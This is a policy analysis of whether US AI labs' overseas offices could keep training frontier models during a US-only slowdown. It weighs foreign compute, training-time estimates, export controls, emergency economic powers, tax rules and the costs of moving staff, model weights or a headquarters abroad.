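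In a US-only slowdown, the government could combine a limit on training at home with letters barring foreign staff from the most capable American models. Researchers in London would then lose access to the weights they would most want to build on. The threat of a letter might be enough to make a company limit access. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners approved by the government, although no known order required it to. S&P Global reported that Kessler told Congress in July that BIS could restrict access to a company's models if the company stayed out of the government's voluntary scheme for reviewing new models before release.

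The June order restricted the use of Fable and Mythos, two existing models made by an American company, but it didn't limit training. Anthropic's foreign staff could have started work on a more powerful model the next day, as long as they didn't use either of those models to build it. If London researchers had trained a new model from scratch on chips in Norway, it would not have been exported from the United States. To restrict it, the Commerce Department would have to argue that it depended on controlled American technology, such as code or know-how from the parent company. That may well be true, because overseas offices work closely with their American colleagues, but it would be much harder to prove than that Anthropic made Fable. Nobody has tested such a claim against a model trained abroad.

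The episode was also too short to show how a determined company would respond. Anthropic said it had deployed the product to hundreds of millions of people, and it could restore access by improving a filter and cooperating on tests. A government that wanted frontier work to stop couldn't offer such easy terms. A restriction lasting a year or more would give the firm a much stronger reason to sue, and give a judge enough time to decide whether Commerce could abandon its old advisory opinions in a private letter. The firm would have a reasonable chance of winning back access for its customers, but a smaller one for staff who handle the weights. Unless the judge suspended the order, those staff would work on older models during the months before a ruling.

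## Could the offices train frontier models without computers in the United States?

Some of the offices could, but probably only one large model at a time, and only if the US government did not interfere with the chips. The four firms seem to keep most of their compute in the United States. The largest foreign site that any of them is known to have arranged to use is in Abu Dhabi, and it did not appear to be running in late November 2026. Once its first phase opens, it could do a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations in about four months. The biggest runs in the United States may already be larger.

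### Where the world's AI chips are

About 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records. All other countries share the remaining 18%. Epoch AI also counted large clusters of chips in May 2025 and found a similar split. The United States had about three-quarters of their total performance and China had 15%, while Germany, Japan and France had very little.

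Epoch AI measures chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 counts as two. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that perhaps 16 million were running. If 18% of the 20 million went to countries other than the United States and China, those countries had about 3.6 million. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million for everything it did.

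In principle, then, there are enough chips abroad to train a frontier model. But they are in dozens of countries, and other customers presumably use most of them already. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that many clusters are available remotely, so those customers may not be in the same countries as the chips.

The European Union's share is less than 5%, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's summary of figures from Epoch AI and the US Federal Reserve. *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, by the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, suggests an even wider gap. It compares the roughly one million Trainium2 chips that Amazon was installing for Anthropic with about 57,000 AI chips in EuroHPC, the EU's network of public supercomputers, a ratio of nearly 18 to one.

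The comparison supports his point that European governments couldn't host Anthropic on their own machines. But it leaves out commercial data centres, so it is a poor guide to what an office in London or Zurich could rent. If the EU has anything close to 5% of the world's chips, those data centres hold several hundred thousand H100-equivalents. The comparison also counts chips instead of computing power, but this probably matters less, because Trainium2s and many of EuroHPC's older chips are both slower than H100s.

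Leicht also assumes that Anthropic would have to keep up with American rivals that were still growing, but a US-only slowdown would limit those rivals too. His argument about timing is stronger. When he wrote, a planned one-gigawatt supercomputer in France was still at the memorandum of understanding stage, and he expected the EU's proposed "AI Gigafactories" to start operating no earlier than 2028.

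### What the four firms have abroad

Nobody seems to have published a full breakdown of any of these firms' compute by country. Redwood Research found no good estimates covering every frontier company, though it reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the United States. Epoch AI's database of large sites covers roughly 46% of the world's AI compute, and most of those sites are American. The database could easily miss a medium-sized site in Finland or Japan.

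A foreign site as big as the largest American ones would be harder to miss. The five largest sites that Epoch AI lists are all in the United States. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,475,000 H100-equivalents.

| Site | Firm | Status in late 2026 | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi (Stargate UAE) | OpenAI | First phase due in December 2026; no running capacity recorded in late November | 253,000 H100-equivalents at first; about 2 million planned by January 2028 |
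| Narvik, Norway | OpenAI, through Microsoft | Under construction; 100 megawatts due in 2027 | 30,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips, on top of an earlier Microsoft order |
| North-east England (Stargate UK) | OpenAI | Paused in April 2026 | 8,000 chips planned, perhaps 31,000 later |
| Nscale's London data centre | Google (reported) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google's own data centres in Europe, Asia and South America | Google | Running | Number of AI chips unknown |
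| Meta's own data centres in Sweden, Denmark, Ireland and Singapore | Meta | Running | Number of AI chips unknown |
| Capacity rented from Amazon, Google and others | Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown |

Google probably has the most AI chips abroad of the four. It owned about five million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025. If only 5% were abroad, that would be 250,000, about as many as the first phase in Abu Dhabi. Google runs data centres in Ireland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Finland, Singapore, Taiwan, Japan and elsewhere, and in September 2025 it opened one at Waltham Cross, just north of London. It may also be adding rented capacity. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity*, Bloomberg reported that Google was taking a London data centre from Nscale, a British company that builds AI data centres and rents out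 their capacity.

Google could also increase this stock faster than the other firms. Broadcom, which works with Google on Google's own chips, shipped about two million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Google doesn't keep all of these for its own research, but an eighth of one quarter's shipments would match Abu Dhabi's first phase if Google had buildings with enough spare power for them.

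Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and its largest AI site is in Ohio. It built its foreign data centres mainly to run Facebook, Instagram and its other apps. Anthropic rents nearly all its compute. It probably had more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, around half of them on one Amazon campus in Indiana, and it has since rented a large data centre in Memphis. Amazon and Google could give Anthropic capacity in their foreign data centres. They probably already give it some to serve customers there, but the amount isn't public.

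OpenAI's foreign projects are the best documented, and two of the three have shrunk. In *Introducing Stargate Norway*, OpenAI promised 100,000 Nvidia chips at Narvik by the end of 2026, but it never completed its agreement with Nscale, the site's developer. In April 2026 Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 chips there, on top of an earlier $6.2 billion commitment, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026).

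OpenAI told ITPro that it would use computers in Norway through Microsoft, as it does in other countries (*Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*). That may be why Fenstad still called OpenAI a customer in September (*Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*, 2026). By then, builders had signed contracts for data center buildings with 100 megawatts of capacity, which they expect to finish in 2027.

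In Britain, OpenAI planned to start with only 8,000 chips, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). It paused the project on 9 April, citing regulation and the cost of energy. Microsoft withdrew in October from a data centre that Nscale plans at Loughton, north-east of London, where the grid connection had slipped to the 2030s, according to Ingham's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (2026). Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* models the economics of data centres in allied countries and concludes that how soon a site can get power matters more than energy prices or tax breaks. A London office that began looking for local computing power only after a slowdown had started could therefore face a long delay.

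The Abu Dhabi project is exceptionally large. The US and Emirati presidents unveiled it in May 2025 as part of a planned five-gigawatt campus, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The builders are G42, an Emirati AI firm, and a group of American companies. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as the user. It projects 253,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and about two million by January 2028.

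Both dates are uncertain. Kamel (2025), in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, reported that the head of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund expected the first phase to be complete by that quarter. The first chips had arrived by the middle of the year, according to Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE's Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*. But Epoch AI still recorded no running capacity on 23 November, and its latest satellite image was a year old, so the site may have opened since or may be behind schedule.

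The site is also within range of Iranian missiles. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a month later Iran's armed forces named Stargate as a target. According to a Reuters report relayed in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), planners now want several smaller sites, some underground. Reuters couldn't establish whether anyone had approved the new plan. Splitting the campus would make it safer but less convenient for a single very large training run, because the chips have to exchange data so quickly. Google did, however, train Gemini 2.5 across more than one data centre.

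### How long would a training run take?

Four numbers determine the length of a training run:

**training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)**

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. They fall short of the peak because they spend time waiting for data, exchanging results and recovering from faults. Suppose a run needs 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and a firm has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, running at 40% utilisation. Together the chips do 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> useful operations a second, so the run takes 2.5 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 290 days.

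That is slightly too long. Epoch AI has found that training runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, so 100,000 of these chips would not quite be enough.

The firms don't publish the size of their current runs. Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year, but it has little data on closed models after early 2025. The table therefore gives times for both 10<sup>27</sup> and 10<sup>28</sup> operations, using the same speed and utilisation and assuming the whole site works on one run.

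| Site | H100-equivalents | Time for 10<sup>27</sup> operations | Time for 10<sup>28</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narvik, 100 megawatts (due 2027) | 130,000–200,000 | 5–7 months | 4–6 years |
| Abu Dhabi, first phase (due December 2026) | 253,000 | 114 days | 3.1 years |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (running) | 1,475,000 | 20 days | 196 days |
| Abu Dhabi, first gigawatt (projected for January 2028) | 2,021,000 | 14 days | 143 days |

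The Narvik range is a rough estimate based on Epoch AI's ratios of compute to power for Abu Dhabi. Stargate UK would have been far too small to train a frontier model. Even if each of its first 8,000 chips had been three times as fast as an H100, a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would have taken more than three years.

Firms can shorten these times by doing some of the arithmetic with less precise, 8-bit numbers, which the chips process about twice as fast. A run entirely in 8-bit arithmetic would take about half as long if utilisation stayed the same. Poor networking or frequent faults would make a run take longer.

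Over nine months, Abu Dhabi's first phase could complete a training run of about 2.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. OpenAI could match the largest American runs there if those are around 10<sup>27</sup>, but if they are closer to 10<sup>28</sup>, it would have to wait for the rest of the site and the American chips to fill it. The site is projected to grow from 253,000 H100-equivalents to two million within about a year. Epoch AI notes that reported export agreements seem to allow G42, Oracle or both to buy about 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year. Each of those chips would have to match 16 or more H100s to meet the projection, so it probably requires a larger allowance, which Washington would have to grant.

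### What else needs the chips?

No firm would want to use its only large foreign site for a single nine-month run. Denain and Wu found that final runs take only a small part of research compute. Without earlier experiments, researchers would have to guess which design to train, and a wrong guess could waste the whole nine months.

Serving customers takes up even more of some firms' chips. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which includes running Gemini for other companies. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind uses slightly less than half of Google's total. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggested that Meta used about half its AI chips to choose which posts and adverts to show people. A firm may keep chips in Ireland because a European bank wants its data processed in the EU, and the firm would have to break a contract to use those chips for research.

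A US-only slowdown could ease this competition, though. If a limit stopped training in the United States but allowed firms to keep selling their existing models, many American chips would be idle. A firm could use them to serve customers in Europe and Asia, and use its foreign chips for research. Responses would take a fraction of a second longer, which most customers wouldn't notice. The swap would need no new chips or buildings, and it would work best for Google, which has many data centres both in the United States and abroad. Contracts that require local processing would limit the swap, and a data centre built for serving may lack the fast internal network that a big training run needs.

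Even without a large training run, an office could use a modest number of foreign chips for hundreds of smaller experiments or for substantial further training of an existing model. In a month, 50,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation could do about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is five times the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill.

### Do AI agents make a small office stronger?

AI agents that write code, start experiments and read the results partly make up for an office's small staff. But they also let each person use more chips, so the office runs out of chips sooner.

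A hypothetical office has 60 researchers and 100,000 chips, and each researcher can keep 500 chips busy with useful experiments. Together they use 30,000, so the office has chips to spare and would gain from hiring. If agents let each researcher run five times as many experiments, the office could use 150,000 chips. It has only 100,000, so its output rises by a factor of 3.3 instead of five. If the agents run on a fifth of those chips, 80,000 remain for experiments and the gain falls to a factor of 2.7.

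Automation therefore helps a small office a great deal at first. Once the chips are all in use, better agents can help only by choosing better experiments or finding ways to do the same work with less compute. The disagreement about automated research is largely about how much compute agents could save in these ways. If an agent found a training method that needed half as many operations, it would help the office as much as doubling its chips.

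Evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly suggests that compute has become more valuable as agents have improved. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Yet the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI attributes this mainly to OpenAI and Anthropic buying all the compute they could as demand for coding and other agents surged. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

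These figures show how hard it would be for an overseas office to rent chips quickly, though they don't measure research directly, because much of the demand comes from customers. The firms would also have less reason to triple their spending on compute if human ideas were their main constraint.

There is a reasonable case that the offices could still make progress with limited compute. Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop if compute growth slows, since companies can still do research and train new models with a fixed amount. An office with 100,000 chips and good AI agents would accomplish much more in 2027 than it could have with the same chips in 2024.

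If a slowdown left existing models on sale, London researchers could also run their agents on computers in Iowa and save the chips in Norway for experiments. That would make the office more productive but leave it dependent on American computers, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic showed how quickly the US government could cut off access.

Automated research weakens the argument that these offices have too few people but strengthens the argument that they have too few chips. It probably helps DeepMind in London more than Anthropic in Zurich, because both would have capable agents but Google has far more compute of its own to run them on.

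### What could Washington do about chips already abroad?

An American AI chip remains subject to US export rules after it leaves the country. The owner may need permission to send it to a third country, and sometimes to transfer it to a new user or put it to a new use. It is harder for the US government to stop an existing user from continuing to use the chip as before.

BIS tried to manage the global supply of advanced chips with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule required licences for these chips worldwide and controlled the weights of some closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private), according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. It was meant to keep powerful AI away from hostile users while supplying trusted countries, not to slow AI development.

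The rule would have treated the overseas offices very differently depending on the country. It exempted close allies, including Britain, France, Norway and Japan, from limits on the quantity of advanced chips they could import. Most other countries, including Switzerland, faced a cap, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). OpenAI's and Anthropic's staff in Zurich would have worked in a country with a quota, unlike their colleagues in London.

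Certain US companies could get a general authorisation to build data centres abroad if they kept at least half their compute in the United States. OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so this condition would have allowed it to have up to 850,000 of them abroad, more than three times the first phase in Abu Dhabi. The condition would not have stopped any of the foreign projects described here, but it would have kept a company from gradually moving most of its compute out of the United States.

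The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, just as companies were due to start complying with most of it. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* more carefully describes this as a decision not to enforce the rule, though people, including Redwood Research, usually say it was rescinded. Guidance from BIS on 31 May 2026 still treated the worldwide licence requirement as part of the regulations, so at that point BIS could have started enforcing it again without any action by Congress.

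In the May guidance, BIS also warned that chips for a company with a Chinese parent need a licence wherever the company puts them. It added that "bona fide operators" of data centres could keep using and servicing the chips they already had "until further notice from BIS," which seems to leave room for BIS to change its mind. Holland & Knight (2026) points out that the guidance doesn't define a bona fide operator.

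The remote-access rule of November 2026 extends this approach to Chinese companies that use chips without owning them. Under that rule, a data centre in Malaysia doesn't need a licence to supply OpenAI's staff in London, because OpenAI is American, and the rule doesn't limit what such a customer trains. In a slowdown, however, BIS could base a similar rule on this one for data centres that supply frontier developers of any nationality, though lawyers would dispute whether powers meant for military and security risks allow it.

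Officials might not need such a rule, because American companies own so much of the world's AI compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the government could lawfully order Google to stop a training run in Finland, Google would have to comply. The same goes for Microsoft and the chips it rents in Narvik, since it controls who uses them.

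Foreign owners have more freedom but still need American suppliers. G42 got its chips with US approval and wants many more. Nscale is British, but Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026) notes that Nvidia is one of its backers. Either company could lose access to future chips if it defied the US government over one customer. Redwood Research makes the same point about chip manufacturers, which the government could threaten to cut off from American equipment and software.

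An office couldn't realistically switch to another supplier. Epoch AI projects that Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028. A chip embargo like the one in S. 4214 would therefore leave overseas offices with only the chips they had when it began.

### How long could an office stay near the frontier?

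A fixed stock of chips quickly becomes small compared with those at the largest sites. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If construction elsewhere continued at that pace, a site that matched the record when a slowdown began and added no chips would have a quarter of the record capacity 14 months later.

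With the first phase running in Abu Dhabi and no new chips, OpenAI could finish a training run of at most about 2.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in nine months. If frontier runs now use 10<sup>27</sup> operations and grow 4.5-fold a year, they would pass that size in about seven months. A firm whose runs are 4.5 times smaller than frontier runs is one year behind in compute, so OpenAI would stay within a year of the frontier for about 19 months. If frontier runs already use 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, it would stay within a year for only about six months. Giving half the chips to experiments and customers would shorten either period by more than five months.

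The growth rate is the weakest assumption, because it comes from years when American firms were expanding freely. If the slowdown held, the frontier would depend mainly on Chinese companies and on whatever the overseas offices produced. If frontier training runs started at 10<sup>27</sup> operations and only doubled each year, OpenAI's Abu Dhabi site would stay within a year of the frontier for about 27 months instead of 19.

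An office with the weights of the firm's latest model could also put off a big training run and spend its first months improving that model through further training and experiments, which need fewer chips. Its work would stay close to the frontier during those months even if the Abu Dhabi site opened late.

An office with a site like Abu Dhabi's first phase could probably keep training frontier models for about a year, and Google's offices might continue for longer if the company has several hundred thousand H100-equivalents abroad. Anthropic's and Meta's offices could probably continue with experiments, but no public evidence shows that either firm has a foreign site large enough for a frontier run. These estimates assume that the US government lets the chips run. If it lawfully ordered the American owners to cut off the offices, the offices could lose most of their compute within a day.

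## Could a firm move its staff, models or headquarters abroad?

A firm could probably give far more work to its foreign staff, and send them the model weights they needed, before the US government reacted. It probably couldn't move its headquarters or most of its researchers if the president objected. People began to discuss such moves seriously in early 2026, when the government punished Anthropic in a dispute over a military contract and some Europeans suggested that the company leave America.

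### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Defense Department but refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In late February, President Trump announced that the department would stop working with the company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, a type of label the government had previously reserved for Chinese and Russian companies such as Huawei. He also seemed to threaten to bar every Pentagon supplier from "any commercial relations" with Anthropic, according to Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026). Anthropic depends on Amazon's data centres and Nvidia's chips, so a ban that broad could have destroyed it.

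Hegseth made the designation in March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation," Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

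On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Defense Department work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

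Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it stayed in the United States. It fought in American courts, filed to sell shares in the country and took more office space in London. Moving its legal home abroad might have weakened its case, because Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its views, and the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no free-speech rights under the US Constitution.

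### Woodruff's case that a firm can't leave

Anders Woodruff set out the main argument against departure in February 2026, in Redwood Research's essay on the subject. He has in mind a company that wants to escape the US government's leverage altogether. His argument rests on four claims:

- The government would notice the departure.
- The president could block it without asking Congress.
- The company could not compete without the assets it left behind.
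- Officials, Congress and the public would want to stop it.

Woodruff thinks a departure would attract the kind of attention that the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin would get if it announced a move to Canada. He also doubts that a company could smuggle its chips out, because smugglers often move a few thousand at a time and a frontier company would need millions. His argument is convincing for chips and large groups of staff, but less so for weights. He thinks outsiders would realise that weights had been moved when a highly capable model appeared without a long training run, but they would see the model only if the firm released it. A London team could work on a copy for months before outsiders saw anything, and firms that serve European customers from local data centres probably keep copies of some models there already.

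A company that left would also lose its American bank accounts and investors. Any foreign bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States would have to turn it away, so it might struggle even to pay salaries. Woodruff thinks that what the staff remembered would not be enough for it to catch up with the companies that stayed. This all seems right for a company trying to become independent, but an overseas office isn't trying to do that and can keep using its parent's money and computers for as long as the US government lets the parent provide them.

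As evidence of the political will to stop a company from leaving, Woodruff cites both parties' support for limits on chip sales and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which described AI dominance as a "national security imperative." He also reports that most of the public favours stopping the export of powerful models, and assumes they would feel the same about a company leaving. He doesn't expect allies to get special treatment. The United States has pressed foreign banks to disclose Americans' accounts, threatened allies to make them enforce chip controls against China, and used sanctions to make European companies stop trading with Iran.

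Events since February mostly support him on allies. Britain asked for an exemption from the June order against Anthropic's models, and Washington told it there was "zero chance" (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). The Pentagon dispute is harder to interpret. The government was willing to seriously damage a leading AI company over contract terms, which matter much less than a departure would. But it was trying to remove Anthropic from government systems, not to keep the company in the country, and a judge blocked its broadest measures.

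### How the president could block a move

Export controls would be the simplest tool. Taking chips out of the country counts as an export even if the company keeps them, so BIS can require a licence. The law also fits model weights well. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest case for export controls because they are the technology itself.

But since BIS removed its classification for model weights in November 2026, a firm seems to need no licence to copy them to a server in London, unless BIS has sent it a letter. Woodruff's claim that moving the intellectual property "would be illegal" is therefore true only once the government has acted. BIS could act quickly, either by sending another letter or, as Mayer Brown suggests, by putting models above some level of ability into a holding category for newly controlled items. It could also restrict who used a copy already in London, as with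 chips, but BIS would then depend on the company to obey, as Anthropic did in June.

Export rules can also apply to people. US citizens and companies need a licence to support certain activities abroad, including work on chemical weapons and on some chips in China. "Support" includes any employment that a person knows may help such an activity, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey of the government's powers by the legal research institute LawAI. Training a language model in Norway is not one of these activities, and lawyers would dispute whether BIS could add it without Congress.

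To stop the money, the president would use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). He must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* then lets him block payments, transfers and other dealings by anyone under US jurisdiction, as long as a foreign country or national has an interest in the property. He has to report to Congress but doesn't need its approval.

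A British subsidiary is a foreign company, so its parent's payments to it would involve the required foreign interest, as would rent paid to a data centre in Norway. The civil penalty can be twice the value of the transaction. The Norwegian training run described earlier would cost $240 million, so paying for it in defiance of an order could bring a fine of $480 million. Anyone who did so deliberately could also face criminal charges.

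It is harder to identify a foreign threat when the company, the model and many of the researchers are American. Woodruff thinks the threat could be that frontier AI had fallen outside US control, which is a little circular because the threat would exist only if the company moved. Still, presidents have a lot of freedom to declare emergencies. LawAI reports that IEEPA was the main or only basis for 65 of the 71 emergencies declared under the general emergencies law since 1976, and courts have rarely questioned whether an emergency was real.

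The Supreme Court limited the act on 20 February 2026, when it ruled that IEEPA does not let the president impose tariffs. Woodruff replies that tariffs are taxes, whereas the act was written to let the president ban transactions. The ruling supports him. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), the majority read the act's other powers as covering sanctions on foreigners and control of "domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce." The second phrase fairly describes an American laboratory that pays for research in London.

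Three of the six justices in the majority also argued that a president needs clear permission from Congress for measures of exceptional economic importance. A company could cite this argument, but the government would probably win, because a freeze on one laboratory's transfers is a much smaller measure than a tariff on most of the world's goods and fits the wording of the act much more closely.

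Two exceptions in IEEPA would still help a firm. Under one, the president can't use the act to stop the export of "information or informational materials," a phrase that covers films, publications and CD-ROMs. LawAI considers it unclear whether model weights count. In 2020, federal judges blocked an attempt to ban the Chinese-owned video app TikTok under IEEPA, partly because of this exception. The exception doesn't limit ordinary export controls, though, so the government could use those to restrict the weights and IEEPA to restrict the money.

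The other exception covers travel, including living expenses abroad. The president could use IEEPA to stop OpenAI from funding its London office, but not to stop a researcher from flying to London and renting a flat.

### Leicht's slower route

In an essay written days after Hegseth's threat, Anton Leicht agrees that no firm could leave outright, citing the shortage of computing power in Europe and the shortage of money. Anthropic hoped to be the first big AI company to sell shares to the public. If it moved, it would have to start again with new underwriters and nervous investors, on an exchange with less capital, while OpenAI listed first in New York. Anthropic also believes that the next few years are decisive, so it would be especially unwilling to lose one of them to a move.

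Anthropic's later filing fits Leicht's prediction, but it doesn't show that the share sale kept the company in the United States, because nearly every other factor also favored staying.

Leicht thinks allies shouldn't make a public offer. Washington knows Anthropic can't leave, so the offer would give the company no bargaining power, and Anthropic would have to reject it loudly to avoid looking disloyal.

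He would prefer allied democracies to attract a "sizeable minority" of US developers' computing power, business and cooperation with governments over time. This would give the companies a hedge against political trouble at home and the allies some influence over a technology they depend on. He compares the allies to oil exporters, some of which have influenced world prices with a single-digit share of supply. In return, the companies could get long government contracts, investment from pension funds and legal permission to train models as freely as in the United States.

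Leicht warns that a company could have a large presence abroad while keeping everything important in America. That describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's London offices in 2026 fairly well.

Woodruff and Leicht partly disagree about gradual moves. Woodruff expects a substantial backlash. Leicht thinks Washington would accept such moves if allies presented them as investment in American companies and let the US government limit what technology could leave. But he also expects punishment "in a heartbeat" if allies appear to be taking the companies away.

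### Did anyone object when the London offices grew?

The firms' expansion in 2026 is a partial test of how US officials would react to a move abroad. Constantin (2026) reported in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* that OpenAI publicly gave its London staff more frontier work, and that OpenAI and Anthropic took record amounts of office space there. No US official seems to have objected in public.

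In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had reviewed them, "because they're American companies," according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). So Washington has intervened over who gets access to the models, but has let the firms decide where their researchers work.

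This is only weak evidence that gradual moves would not provoke a backlash, because London's growth took nothing away from California. Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold in less than two years, and most of the new employees must have joined in the United States. Officials might react differently if a firm closed a research team in San Francisco and opened the same team in London a week later.

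Critics of Woodruff also ask why a government that lets Nvidia sell advanced chips to China and approves huge data centres in the Gulf would stop a laboratory from leaving. Woodruff considers this weak evidence that Washington is more permissive than he thought. He argues that chip sales are different because American companies keep the profits, other countries come to rely on American technology, and the government can stop the sales later, whereas it could hardly force a company to come back.

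These are good reasons to expect more resistance to a departing headquarters than to chip sales. But an overseas office resembles the chip sales in all three respects: its profits go to the American parent, its customers depend on an American company, and managers can quickly bring a project home. By Woodruff's criteria, we should therefore expect Washington to tolerate a gradual shift abroad, at least while it isn't trying to limit the work itself.

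### What would a quiet shift cost?

US tax law treats research abroad less favorably than research in the United States. A law Congress passed in July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of US research in the year they spend the money, starting with 2025. It kept an older rule that spreads deductions for foreign research over 15 years. That rule depends on where the researchers work, so it covers research by OpenAI's British company even though the company charges the costs to its American parent.

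Suppose a profitable firm spends $100 million on research. If the work is in California, the deduction saves it $21 million in tax in the first year, at the federal rate of 21%. If the work is in London, the firm must spread the deduction over 15 years, starting halfway through the first year. It therefore deducts only a thirtieth of the cost in the first year, which saves it $0.7 million, and gets the rest of the $21 million over the next 15 years. At 8% interest, the delay costs the firm about $8.5 million, or 8.5% of its spending on the research.

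Google and Meta would notice this surcharge, but a firm with no taxable profit loses little by waiting for a deduction. Britain's tax credit for research also offsets part of the surcharge. The firms expanded in London anyway, so the surcharge evidently doesn't decide where they put people. Avoiding a year's delay to a flagship model would be worth far more to them than avoiding the surcharge.

Transferring intellectual property abroad could cost more. If an American parent transfers ownership of its weights and methods to a foreign subsidiary, US tax law generally treats the transfer as a sale and taxes the parent on payments that rise with the income the property earns. Nobody knows what a frontier model's weights will earn, so the parent would also risk a long dispute with the tax authorities. The firm can avoid both the tax and the dispute by keeping ownership in the US. OpenAI's and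 Google's British companies already do research for the rest of their groups for a fee, and they could do much more on the same terms.

Tax law is a much bigger obstacle to moving the headquarters. Some American companies used to cut their taxes through inversions, in which a new foreign parent took over the American company while the shareholders stayed the same. Under a 2004 law, the United States taxes the new parent as an American company if the old shareholders hold at least 80% of it. The main exception is for a group with at least a quarter of its employees, pay, assets and income in the new country. Anthropic has about 4% of its employees in London, well below that threshold.

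A company that inverted anyway would still pay tax as an American company, but export law would treat it as a foreign one. Its American laboratories could then need a licence to share controlled technology with their own parent company. Leicht similarly argues that Washington could deny computing power to a newly foreign Anthropic more easily than to an American one. The shareholders would also have to approve the change, and it's hard to see why they would.

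Staff may be reluctant to move abroad. Britain readily gives visas to well-paid researchers, but many have partners with jobs or children in school, and American citizens must file US tax returns wherever they live. Immigrants with green cards can also lose their permanent residence if they are away for long. A firm could offer large share awards to those who moved, but a rival in San Francisco could offer nearly as much to those who stayed. In a slowdown the rival's work would be less interesting, which might persuade some staff to move, though nobody has good evidence on how many.

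Reassigning projects to people who already live in London avoids all these obstacles except the tax surcharge.

### Would a government that imposed the slowdown block an exit?

A president who wanted the slowdown would be more likely than a president in normal times to block a firm from moving abroad. Officials now want frontier AI in America so that America leads. If they had limited it because they thought it dangerous, a laboratory that continued the work in London would defeat the purpose. They would also be watching the firms closely and would know which projects they had stopped, so they would be more likely to notice if the same projects resumed under a British manager.

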